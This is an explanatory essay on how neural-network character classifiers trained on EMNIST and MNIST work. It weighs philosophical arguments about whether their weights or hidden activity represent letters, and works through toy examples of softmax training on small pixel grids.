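# Whether character-recognition networks represent letters, and what pictures of their trained weights show

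## How a network learns to read single characters

Optical character recognition turns images of writing into text. Its smallest task is to name a single letter or digit that has already been cut out of the page. Since the 1990s, a common tool for this has been the artificial neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running labelled examples through the formula. A character classifier is a network that takes an image of one character and gives a score to each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the twenty-six letters. A good classifier names most handwritten a's correctly, although nobody has given it a rule for the shape of an a. Whether anything inside it represents the letter is a harder question, and answering it requires knowing the network's parts.

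### From Pandemonium to LeNet

The idea of sorting letters through layers of simple detectors is older than the networks that now do it. In 1959 Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a scheme called Pandemonium, in which small processes called demons work in stages. The first stage records the image. Feature demons then respond to features such as a vertical line or a curve. Each letter has its own cognitive demon, so the design itself specifies which part of the system represents the letter R. A cognitive demon "yells" louder the more of its letter's features are present, and a decision demon picks the loudest.

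In the late 1980s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories that included John Denker and Yann LeCun moved from designing features by hand to having networks learn them in training. Their 1988 network for handwritten zip codes still had hand-designed detectors in its early layers, but a year later LeCun and colleagues used training examples to set every layer. The LeNet series that followed ended in 1998 with a version that had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. By 2001, bank machines built around it were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day. Unlike the classifiers described below, this version could include a hand-made 7 by 12 pixel drawing of each character, which its last layer compared with 84 internal values.

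### One handwritten a, step by step

In *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) prepared images of handwritten characters, such as a lower-case a written on a form, from a large collection of scans. They started with a black-and-white scan of 128 by 128 pixels, blurred it slightly, cropped it to the ink, centred the result in a square with a narrow blank border, and shrank the square to 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. This removes information about how large the writer made the letter. The final image is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for blank paper to 255 for full ink. *Example: Character Recognition*, an online lesson with code, prints a whole digit in this form, rescaled to run from 0.01 to 1. The printout has long stretches of 0.01, with short runs near 0.99 where the pen went.

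In the simplest kind of network, all 784 numbers go to every unit of the first hidden layer ("hidden" because it is neither the input nor the answer). A unit is a small sum. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, a number that belongs to the connection between that pixel and that unit. It then adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number called the bias, and passes on the result, commonly with anything below zero replaced by zero:

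activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's the weights and b the bias. Ink on a pixel with a large positive weight raises the unit's value, and ink on a pixel with a negative weight lowers it. The result is the unit's activation for this image. The units of the next layer do the same calculation on these activations, with their own weights, and so on through the later layers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes the whole network as this one step repeated. Without the cut at zero, or some other nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the hidden units would add nothing.

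The last layer has one unit for each class. This layer does not set negative weighted sums to zero, and its raw scores are called logits. A classifier for the alphabet has 26 logits, one of them for the class that includes a. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a toy network has only three classes, a, o and u, and an image produces logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the program prints "a", the class with the highest score. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the program could pick the same answer from the logits alone. The scores for a, o and u sum to one for any image, even a drawing of a chair.

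### Convolutional networks

The network described so far is fully connected, meaning that every unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a site of animated mathematics, examines a small one trained on digits, with two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 weights and biases. It correctly identifies about 96 per cent of new images. According to the lesson, its training makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, people could no longer read the images, but a network like this would train just as well. A pattern learned in one corner of the grid also doesn't carry over to another.

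A convolutional network builds both facts into its design. Each of its early units takes input from a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, and units at every position share the same nine weights, so one set of weights produces a map of where a small pattern occurs. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (Nouri, 2026) describes a typical network of this type trained on letters. The first layer applies 32 such sets of weights, which takes only 288 weights for the whole image. Later layers apply windows to the maps below them, and two pooling steps each keep only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height of the maps. After seven convolutional layers there are 128 maps of 7 by 7 values. The remaining layers are fully connected, with those 6,272 values feeding 256 units, which feed the 26 logits. The network has 1,908,730 adjustable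 numbers, and about 1.6 million of them are in the step from 6,272 values to 256.

### Training

Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and the usual one is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The label is the class number that the dataset's makers assigned to the image. For the toy image above, the error is about 0.17 if the label is a, which got a probability of 0.84, and about 3.2 if the label is u, which got 0.04. The error is zero only if the network gives the labelled class a probability of one.

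A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Each weight is moved a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with the next images. Nouri trains on 112,320 images, 256 at a time, and keeps the weights from the 24th pass through them, after roughly 10,500 updates. Nouri also spreads about 5 per cent of the target evenly over all 26 classes. Other measures of error work as well. The network in *Example: Character Recognition* minimises the squared difference between its ten outputs and the desired ones, and reaches 96.73 per cent accuracy on digits with a single hidden layer of 50 units.

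A network could memorise its training images and still fail on new ones, as Hanada explains. Engineers therefore keep a test set out of training and report the share of its images that the network names correctly. They also must not use the test set to choose between versions of the network, because the choice would then be fitted to those images. Nouri sets aside another 12,480 images for making that choice.

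After training ends, the weights stop changing, and the network uses the same ones for every image, whether it shows an a or a z. The weights exist even when there is no image, whereas activations are computed for each image. Two handwritten a's produce two sets of 256 activations in the last hidden layer of Nouri's network, both computed with the same weights. A picture of a unit's weights therefore shows a permanent part of the network, while a picture of its activity shows how the network responded to one input.

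### The datasets, and how well networks do on them

Most of the evidence about these networks comes from two image collections, both derived from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. MNIST, from the 1990s, contains 70,000 images of the digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its small size and simple format have made it the standard benchmark, and much of the research on how character classifiers work internally uses it. That research is about digits, so applying its findings to letters requires further justification.

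EMNIST, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2017, adds letters in the same 28 by 28 format. *The EMNIST Dataset*, the note that accompanies the files, lists six versions. The full collection has 814,255 characters in 62 classes. A balanced selection of digits and letters has 131,600 images in 47 classes. EMNIST Letters, the version that matters most here, has 145,600 images in 26 classes, because it groups the capital and lower-case forms of each letter. (A table in the 2017 paper gives 103,600 images and 37 classes for this version, but Nouri's 124,800 training and 20,800 test images add up to the number in the note.) EMNIST is still in practical use. *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes its training images from it because a network needs many examples of each class.

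Networks can now read single digits almost perfectly. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on intellectual property law that uses MNIST to check a statistical method, trains an updated LeNet with cross-entropy and, without any special effort, gets 99.1 per cent of the test images right. Cohen and colleagues were already citing results above 99.7 per cent in 2017, and remarked that at this level one may start to doubt the labels.

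Letters are harder to recognise than digits. In the same 2017 paper, a classifier with no hidden layer correctly identified 85 per cent of the digits in the MNIST-sized part of EMNIST and only 56 per cent of the letters. Nouri's convolutional network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, now reaches 95.63 per cent on EMNIST Letters. More than half of its 908 errors in 20,800 test images come from two pairs of letters, with 344 confusions between I and L and 137 between G and Q. A human reader would probably make some of these mistakes too, since a capital I and a lower-case l can be the same vertical stroke and the images show no surrounding word.

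These scores apply to new images of the same kind as the training images. In the early 1990s, systems trained on the census employees' digits had error rates below 1 per cent on that group's writing and about 10 per cent on the students'. MNIST therefore mixes the two groups in both its training and test sets, as does the dataset from Cohen and colleagues. A high test score is good evidence that a network can read unseen handwriting from those forms, but much weaker evidence that it can read other people's writing, and no evidence that it can read printed fonts.

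### Where the letter might be

If the network gives "a" the highest score for nearly every "a" in the test set, we can look for a representation of the letter in the output unit, the hidden activity and the weights.

The output unit is the obvious candidate for representing a letter. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) describes the standard arrangement for digits, in which each of ten output neurons is assigned one digit and the correct neuron must have the highest value. A letter classifier likewise has a unit for *a*, which is the closest thing in it to Selfridge's demon. But engineers gave each letter a separate unit before training began, so the separation is not evidence of what the network learned.

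Hidden activity is harder to interpret than the output because nobody assigns any of the 256 hidden units to a letter. If these units represent the letter a, their activations for many different a's must have something in common that their activations for o's and u's lack. Testing this requires running many images through the network and comparing the activations.

Training changes only the network's weights, so whatever it has learned about the letter a must be in them in some form, though perhaps not one that anyone would recognise as an a. It doesn't have to be in every layer. The best network in Cohen and colleagues' 2017 tests had 10,000 hidden units and named 85.15 per cent of the letters correctly, yet the fitting procedure computed only the weights from the hidden units to the output. The weights leading into the hidden units were random numbers, so a picture of them for any hidden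 unit would show only noise.

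## What would count as a representation of a letter

The word "banana" contains six letters if every mark on the page counts, or three if only the different letters, b, a and n, count. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce supplied terms for this distinction in 1906. Each mark is a token, one written or printed instance, while b, a and n are types, the letters as such. Every image in EMNIST shows a token, but the question of whether a network represents the letter a is about the type.

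Tokens of one type needn't look alike. A capital A has two slanting strokes and a crossbar. The a in most books has a hook curling over a small bowl, while many people write a circle with a stroke down its right side. Different shapes that count as the same letter are called allographs. A hurried handwritten a may even look far more like an o than like a capital A, so shape isn't what makes A and a the same letter.

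### Two accounts of a letter

On one account, a letter is an abstract type defined by its role in writing. A and a share a name and a place in the alphabet, and swapping one for the other rarely changes which word is written. Their shapes show none of this, which is partly why the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the question of what all a's have in common so seriously. If this account is right, what makes something an a is settled before anyone builds a classifier, and the network may capture it or miss it. A network whose only input is pixels has little besides the labels from which to learn that A and a belong together.

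The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure took nearly the opposite view. In lectures that colleagues published in 1916 as the *Course in General Linguistics*, he used letters to explain how the parts of a language get their identity. He said that one person may write t in several ways, and all that matters is that nobody confuses it with that person's l, d and other letters. It makes no difference whether the letter is made with a pen or a chisel, or in black or white. On this account, a letter is whatever is not confused with the other letters of the same system.

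A character classifier fits Saussure's description rather well, because softmax turns the score for each class into a share of a total. The toy network from earlier had logits of 4 for a, 2 for o and 1 for u. Deleting the o unit raises the probability of a from 0.84 to 0.95, although the image, the remaining weights and the logit for a do not change.

But a network can tell letters apart with very little information. One trained only on a and z might check only for a straight stroke along the top. It would never confuse the two letters, which is all that Saussure's criterion requires, yet it would be odd to say that a missing top stroke is the letter a. Saussure's letters also stood for sounds, and a whole community of writers kept them distinct, whereas a classifier only has to distinguish the letters that someone chose for a dataset.

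### One unit or many

In a localist representation, a single unit in the network would stand for the letter *a*, just as each of Selfridge's cognitive demons stood for one letter. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units would stand for it, and each unit would take part in the patterns for many different things. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) quotes a 1986 passage in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew this contrast. Hinton wrote that the units of a distributed code stand for small features, and that only the pattern as a whole has a meaning worth analysing.

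In a made-up example of how this could work for letters, four units each respond to one feature: a closed loop, a vertical stroke on the left, a vertical stroke on the right, or a tail below the line. An o activates only the loop unit. A handwritten a activates the loop and right-stroke units, and a q activates those two and the tail unit. A b activates the loop and left-stroke units, and a p activates those two and the tail unit. Together the four units distinguish five letters, though none of them responds only to a. Inactive units are part of the code too, since a and q differ only in whether the tail unit is active.

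NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, turns English spelling into speech sounds. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, use it to show that one network can contain both localist and distributed codes. On the input side, single units stand for single letters, so the code is localist for letters but distributed for words. Nobody assigned the 80 hidden units between the input and the output to stand for anything.

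To find out what those units did, the researchers took each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as c pronounced like k, and averaged the hidden activity over the words containing it. A typical pairing strongly activated about 15 of the 80 units. When the researchers grouped the average patterns by similarity, vowels and consonants formed separate clusters, and among the vowels, the pairings for the letter a all clustered together. The same vowel clusters appeared in every network they analysed, even though the networks started from different random weights and their individual units behaved very differently. Churchland and Sejnowski call the code "neither local nor completely distributed", since each unit responds to several pairings but not all.

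A distributed representation of a letter would look something like this, but NETtalk never has to recognise a shape. Its input already includes a unit for the letter a, so that shared unit may explain some of the clustering. It can't explain all of it, because the consonants clustered more by sound than by letter. The result is about spelling and sound, and a network that starts from pixels has a harder task. The averages also don't show how far the activity for any one word strays from its cluster.

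### An argument that the letter is not represented

Someone can accept all of this and still deny that a character classifier represents letters. The argument goes as follows.

1. Training only fits weights to labelled images.
2. After training, nothing inside the network corresponds one to one to the letter.
3. A representation of the letter would have to correspond to it one to one.
4. So the network does not represent the letter.

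The claim about training describes the procedure correctly, but the word "only" is a problem. Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, holds that such networks learn conditional probabilities, and he still asks what else they might have learned. Boge, another philosopher of science, agrees that a deep network is in a sense just a function with adjustable numbers fitted to data. He points out that a human body is, biochemically, just a very complicated molecular system, yet it can do things that simpler ones can't. Knowing how the weights were fitted doesn't tell us what arrangement they ended up in. Fitting might produce one hidden unit that responds only to a's, a pattern spread over hundreds of units, or neither, so someone has to examine the trained network to find out.

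### Does anything inside match the letter?

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) come close to arguing that nothing in a network would count as a representation of a letter. They criticise researchers who read a neural network as if it were a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The person who sets up a Turing machine decides what a 1 in a given cell means. These researchers suppose that training produces similar symbols, each standing for one thing in the world, without anyone assigning their meanings. Beckmann and colleagues see little technical or empirical reason to believe this, and they point out that nobody can yet break the network's computation down into steps that operate on symbols.

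They make one exception, in a parenthesis, for "input and output nodes". This exception is important in a letter classifier because the output unit for "a" corresponds one to one with that letter. The claim that nothing in the network does so can therefore be true only of the hidden layers. Still, the output unit's correspondence is trivial, since engineers fixed it before training began.

Beckmann and colleagues consider an objection about the hidden layers that comes from engineering practice. Engineers often take the activations of a late layer, known as an embedding, from a network trained on one task and use them as the input for another. Because this works, an engineer might conclude that the embedding represents something. Beckmann and colleagues answer that an embedding belongs to one particular image and not to a general property, and that no one can recover the image from it exactly.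 The embedding of one handwritten a isn't a representation of the letter, but the embeddings of thousands of a's may have something in common that could be one. If anything, the point about recovering the image seems to me to support the engineer's conclusion, because a code for the letter should discard the slant and thickness of the particular a.

They also note that a network trained on upright faces would fail on upside-down ones, whereas a system that had translated the face into symbols could turn it upright. This is a poor test for letters, because turning a letter upside down can make it a different letter, as when u becomes n or d becomes p.

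Most of their examples are faces, rotated photographs and language models, so applying their argument to letters extends it. They reject the symbolic reading of networks in the preprint's abstract, but only propose an alternative to it in the abstract of *An Alternative to Cognitivism* (2023), the version published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The milder wording suits the evidence better. Nobody has found symbols in the hidden layers, which is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that a search for something letter-like in a small classifier would fail.

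### Does a representation have to match one to one?

This is the weakest step in the argument. Churchland and Sejnowski compare it with an old mistake in biology. Some scientists could not see how a baby could come from an egg and a sperm, so they concluded that the sperm must contain a tiny human that only had to grow. They were right that the structure had to come from somewhere, but DNA looks nothing like a baby. A network could likewise have an organised code for letters without containing anything shaped like a letter, or any single part that corresponds to one. NETtalk's organisation into clusters, for example, appears only at the level of groups of units.

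Duede (2023) describes a problem with dropping the requirement in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. If every weight helps to represent every content, then only the whole network can represent anything, and there is no particular place to look for the letter a. Each unit's contribution would also be an accident of training, since another random start or a few more images would change it. Duede concludes that the distributed nature of networks gives no reason to think their parts have meanings, although it would explain why nobody could find such meanings if they existed.

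The NETtalk results partly address the worry about accidents. The same clusters of vowels appeared in every training run, even though individual units varied. A pattern that recurs in every run is a much better candidate for a representation than the behaviour of one unit in one network. But someone still has to find such a pattern in a character classifier, and calling the classifier's code distributed doesn't show that it has one.

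### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a learned concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). The part can be a single variable or a combination of many, so the definition allows for distributed codes. Under this definition, a network represents the letter a if it has a unit or group of units that is active when the image shows an a, and without which the network can no longer recognise a's properly.

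Freiesleben thinks that networks may well learn human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. His evidence comes from networks trained on photographs. David Bau and colleagues used a method called network dissection to compare the outlines people had drawn around objects in photographs with the regions where a given unit was most active. They divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. Freiesleben objects that even the best examples they showed reached only about 30 per cent, and that 4 per cent was enough for a unit to count as matching a concept. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

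In a follow-up study, the researchers removed individual units. According to Freiesleben, this lowered performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do only minor damage. That doesn't follow, because if the units are redundant, the network could lose any one of them with little effect and still fail if all 37 were removed. Small losses from single removals are evidence against a localist code, which is Freiesleben's main point, but they are what one would expect from a distributed code.

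The output unit for "a" meets both of his conditions. Its score is high for a's, and without it the network can never answer "a". The network's design guarantees that dependence, so the conditions are informative only when the candidate representation is in a hidden layer.

A unit's activity alone is a poor guide to what it represents. Churchland and Sejnowski describe another network, trained to compute the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. Some of its hidden units responded best to bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex that many researchers had taken for edge detectors, but these units helped compute curvature. Their function could be identified only by tracing their connections to the output. Similarly, a hidden unit that is most active for handwritten a's could turn out to help the network rule out o.

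### A stand-in for the concept

Even a part that meets both conditions might fall well short of what a reader has. Someone who knows the letter a can name it, write it, use it in spelling, put it in alphabetical order and change it into a capital. A character classifier can only name it. Boge calls something with this kind of partial success a functional concept proxy. Relative to a set of tasks, it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set.

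Boge's reasons for withholding the word "concept" also apply to letters. He draws on work by the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who discuss a parrot named Alex that could answer questions about the colour and shape of objects. On their account, having the concept of one colour requires a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. For letters, the two dimensions could be identity (a or o) and case (capital or lower). A classifier with 26 merged classes has no outputs for case. One trained on the 62 classes of the full EMNIST collection has separate outputs for A, a, O and o, but nothing in the list links A with a any more than with O. Any evidence that the network treats identity and case as separate dimensions will have to come from its hidden activity.

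Even simple systems can have proxies. When a referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", Boge replied that it presumably does, but only because people built it that way. He thinks deep networks are special because they can develop proxies that nobody put in. By this standard, the output unit for the letter "a" is at least partly hand-made, and a hidden pattern for "a" would be more interesting. Boge also allows us to infer a proxy from good performance alone, without locating it. It is therefore hard to deny that an accurate letter classifier has a proxy for "a", but knowing this tells us very little about where the proxy is or whether it is discrete.

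### Doing the work of a letter, or being about one

Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "representation", which Duede separates. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal pattern with identifiable effects on behaviour. Duede regards it as trivial that networks have representations of this kind. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target because its parts resemble, denote or otherwise correspond to parts of that target. The input and output layers qualify because people take their numbers to denote something, such as the darkness of a spot on the paper or the letter a. Duede finds no good reason to assume anything similar about the hidden layers.

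One of his arguments concerns the common idea that each layer builds a more abstract representation from the one before. He says a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard, even if much of the information about the trees survives. If each layer represents the layer below it, that doesn't show whether any of them represents a thing in the world. The last hidden layer of a letter classifier could therefore carry all the information needed to tell "a" from "o" without representing letters.

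Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a related doubt about experiments that test whether a hidden layer contains some piece of information, or that alter the layer's activity to see whether the network uses it. Kieval argues that these methods mainly explain the model and don't give people a representation from which they can learn about the world. That is a serious limitation for a scientist who hopes to discover something about proteins by inspecting a network. It matters much less here, because we already know what the letter a is and want to explain the model.

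So Duede and Freiesleben can both be right. An experiment could show that a hidden pattern is active for a's and that the network needs it to answer "a", which would make the pattern a representation in the functional sense. Whether the pattern is also about the letter would depend on whether something ties it to that letter and not only to a class number.

### Five tests

Anyone who claims to have found a representation of the letter "a" in a network can point to a unit, a group of units, or a pattern of activity as the candidate. The accounts above suggest five ways to test it.

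The candidate should be active when the network is shown the letter, which Freiesleben calls coactivation. The test has to include other letters, since a unit that responds to every *a* and also to every *o* is responding to a round shape. Freiesleben also warns that if the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, a pattern that seems to stand for basketballs may stand for orange.

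The network's answer should depend on the candidate. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means switching the candidate off and running the same images again. This should impair recognition of a's much more than recognition of other letters. Where several units may do the same job, researchers need to switch them off together, as the 37 airplane units illustrate.

The candidate should be discrete rather than graded. A cell on a Turing machine's tape, for example, holds one symbol or another. A classifier's printed answer is also discrete, but only because the program picks the highest score, and the scores themselves can take any value. A better test uses a series of images that turn an a into an o by small steps. A discrete code would stay almost constant and then switch, while a graded one would change gradually. A candidate can fail this test and still be active for a's and necessary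 for recognising them, so the result bears more on what kind of representation it is than on whether it is one.

A candidate representation of a letter should also respond to the letter's different allographs, such as A, the a of printed books and the handwritten a. In a network whose classes merge capital and lower-case forms, the output unit for a does this whenever the network answers correctly, because it was trained to. The hidden layers are more revealing, because they may keep the two forms apart until the last step, where the weights merely add them together under one class number. The test is harder still if it includes allographs that were missing from the training images.

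Finally, the candidate should be intrinsic, meaning that it survives when someone renames the labels or changes the rival classes. An engineer can turn the output unit for a into the output unit for b by editing the label mapping, without changing any weights, because only the mapping connects the unit with a letter. This edit would not affect a hidden pattern that groups images of a's together, although nothing in the pattern would identify which letter those images show.

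Changing the classes a letter competes with requires retraining the network. Engineers could leave out o, or put A and a in separate classes, and check whether the same grouping forms again. Saussure would have seen no reason to expect it to, because on his account a letter has no identity apart from the letters it contrasts with. A candidate that passed the other tests but failed this one could still represent a letter in his sense, though only relative to a particular list of classes. It would not satisfy someone who thinks of the letter a as an abstract type.

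## How labels tie pixels to letters

An image of an "a" in EMNIST consists of 784 pixel values and is labeled only with a class number. The network never receives the letter's name, sound or place in the alphabet. It can learn only how patterns of pixels relate to class numbers, and the measure of error determines which answers count as best.

### What the lowest error requires

Some images are ambiguous. A plain vertical stroke, for example, could be a capital I or a lower-case l. Suppose a training set contains 100 identical images of this stroke, 60 labeled L and 40 labeled I. The network has to give the same output for all 100. If it gives L a probability of 0.9 and I a probability of 0.1, its average cross-entropy over the 100 images is about 0.98. An even split lowers the average to 0.69. The lowest possible average, 0.67, comes from giving L 0.6 and I 0.4, which match their shares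 of the labels.

The same holds for any number of classes. Suppose a share pₖ of the images with certain pixel values have label k, and the network gives that label the probability qₖ. The average error on those images is

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

This is larger than the error with q equal to p by the sum of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) over all classes. That sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every qₖ equals pₖ. Minimising cross-entropy therefore pushes the outputs towards the probability of each label given the pixels. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses this fact in a proof that assumes the network can produce the true probabilities.

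Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave short proofs of this result in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, for squared error and for a version of cross-entropy that treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. Hand-printed letters were one of their examples. Engineers at the time often took an output well away from zero and one as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann pointed out that it may instead mean that the classes overlap, as I and L do.

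If the pixels don't distinguish two letters, changing the training error can't help the network separate them. An experiment by Nouri fits this explanation. Nouri added a term to the training error that pushed eight often-confused pairs of letters apart. Confusions between I and L fell only from 344 to 334, and those between G and Q rose from 137 to 145.

The probabilities also depend on how common each letter is in the training set. Cohen and colleagues note that the full EMNIST collection contains letters roughly as often as English does, while EMNIST Letters has 5,600 images of each. If a stroke is equally typical of two letters, a network trained on equal numbers of both should give each a probability of 0.5. On real forms where one of the two is three times as common as the other, the correct probability for the more common letter would be 0.75. Richard and Lippmann explain that engineers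 can correct for such a difference after training, but only if they know about it.

### Where the account runs out

No standard theorem guarantees that networks estimate these probabilities, so Freiesleben accepts that they do on the basis of their practical success. He also notes that the best possible answer is defined only for inputs that can occur. A drawing of a chair never appears where a letter should be on a handwriting form, so there is no correct probability that it is an "a". The network's output for it is a by-product of fitting other images.

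Even on ordinary inputs, a network may be unable to produce the right probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is a single number. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the right probability is one half. Outside that range, one class is certain. Logistic regression, which amounts to a two-class network with no hidden layer, can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives the wrong probabilities. Always answering one half would be better calibrated, meaning that a label given a probability of 0.5 would be correct half the time, but its cross-entropy is higher.

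Larger networks can draw more complicated curves, but they can be poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues report that this was true of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which were trained to fit small datasets exactly. They suggest that in such cases a low error on the training images is very different from a low error on new ones. So when a letter classifier gives new images a 0.95 probability of being an a, it may be right more or less than 95% of the time, and someone would have to check this on test images.

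### The update rule

A network with no hidden layer shows most clearly how training gets from labels to weights. Each class k has one weight for every pixel, and its logit is the sum of the pixel values times those weights. Let tₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and let qₖ be the probability the network gives to class k. For one training image, the weight from pixel i to class k changes by

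step size × (tₖ − qₖ) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of the pixel. The bracket comes from softmax and cross-entropy together: if the logit of class k rises slightly, the error changes at the rate qₖ − tₖ, so the update goes the other way. The pixel value appears because a weight affects the logit only in proportion to the ink it multiplies.

Each update adds a faint copy of the image to the weights of the labelled class and subtracts fainter copies from the weights of the other classes. The copy is strongest when the network is most wrong. A pixel that is blank in every training image never changes any weight.

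Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that if the weights of a network like this one start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the training images throughout training. The last layer of a deeper network follows the same rule, with hidden activations in place of pixels. Backpropagation passes the same differences between label and prediction to the layers below.

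### L against T

A three-by-three grid of pixels, numbered row by row, is enough to show the whole process. L has ink on pixels 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and T on pixels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Ink counts as 1 and blank paper as 0.

All the weights start at zero, so the network gives each letter a probability of one half for either image. Suppose the step size is 1. The image of L has the label L, so the difference between the target and the probability for class L is 1 − 0.5, and training adds half of the image to L's weights. For the image of T, the difference for class L is 0 − 0.5, so training subtracts half of that image from L's weights. Together, the two changes make L's weights equal to (L − T)/2, where L and T are the pixel values of the two images. T's weights are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

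Pixels 4, 7 and 9, which only L uses, now have a weight of ½ for L, and pixels 2, 3 and 5, which only T uses, have a weight of −½. Pixels 1 and 8 have a weight of 0 because both letters use them and the two changes cancel.

When the network sees the L again, its logit for L is 3 × ½ = 1.5 and its logit for T is −1.5. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.95 for L. After one step, the network reads both letters correctly. Drawn as a picture, the positive weights it uses to recognize L would show a short upright bar at the lower left and a separate dot in the bottom right corner. They don't form an L, because the top of the stem and the middle of the foot are missing.

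### Adding a rival

The first step can be repeated from zero weights with a third class, the letter I, which is a vertical stroke on pixels 2, 5 and 8. The network gives each class a probability of one third, so L's weights gain two thirds of the image of L and lose one third each of the images of T and I. The table compares L's new weights with those from the two-letter network.

| Pixels | Letters with ink there | L's weight with T as rival | L's weight with T and I as rivals |
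|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, T | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 5 | T, I | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| 3 | T | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| 4, 7, 9 | L | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | L, T, I | 0 | 0 |

L's weight on pixel 1 has gone from 0 to 1/3, though no image of L has changed. Ink on that pixel used to be no help in telling the two letters apart, since both had it. Now it is evidence against I. The weights on pixels 6 and 8 are zero because no letter uses pixel 6 and every letter uses pixel 8.

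T's weight on pixel 1 is also 1/3, so the pixel still does nothing to separate L from T. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a pixel would change no probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The network's probabilities therefore determine how L's weights differ from those of the other letters, but not the values of L's weights.

The three-letter network is not fully trained. Given the L, it assigns the correct label a probability of 0.94. Given the I, it produces logits of 2/3 for both T and I, because every pixel of the I is also part of the T. Further training in small steps would separate the two logits, because T has ink on pixels 1 and 3 and I does not.

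So these weights record contrasts with rival letters, much as Saussure's account of letters suggests, and they fail the test of being intrinsic. The network in this example has no hidden layer. In a deeper network, the argument applies directly to the last layer, but the hidden layers may or may not depend as much on the list of rivals.

### What the label mapping adds

The weights in this example would have the same values if the two classes were called "cat" and "dog". The names come from the label mapping, which the network never receives.

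Suppose someone swapped the class numbers of a and b throughout EMNIST Letters. Softmax and cross-entropy treat all classes alike, so if the starting weights of the two output units were also swapped, training would go through the same steps and produce identical weights in the hidden layers. Only the order of the outputs would differ, and editing the label mapping would correct it. All of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ ways to number 26 classes give the network the same problem, so a class's name or number carries no information about shape.

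The labels determine which images the network learns to group together, so moving images from one class to another would change its weights. If half the a's were put in the same class as the o's, the network would have to find a boundary between two kinds of a.

The labels don't indicate why images in the same class belong together. Freiesleben mentions a network that learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which worked for reproducing the grouping in its training photographs. In a letter dataset, any mark that happened to appear mainly with one class would be as useful to the network as the letter's shape.

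### One class or two for A and a

EMNIST groups the same kind of image into classes in different ways. Its full collection comes with two sets of labels for the same images. One set keeps every capital separate from its lower-case form. The other merges the two forms of 15 letters, such as C, O and S, which leaves 47 classes including the digits. NIST suggested these mergers because the forms look alike. The remaining 11 letters, A, B, D, E, F, G, H, N, Q, R and T, keep a class for each form. EMNIST Balanced uses the same 47 classes, so A and a have separate classes there, but they share one in EMNIST Letters.

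Both datasets give C and c the same label, which their similar shapes are enough to justify. A and a share a label only in EMNIST Letters, because they are the same letter of the alphabet. This labeling brings the idea of the letter as an abstract type into the training data. Cohen and colleagues note that classifiers trained on EMNIST Letters must connect two different forms with one label.

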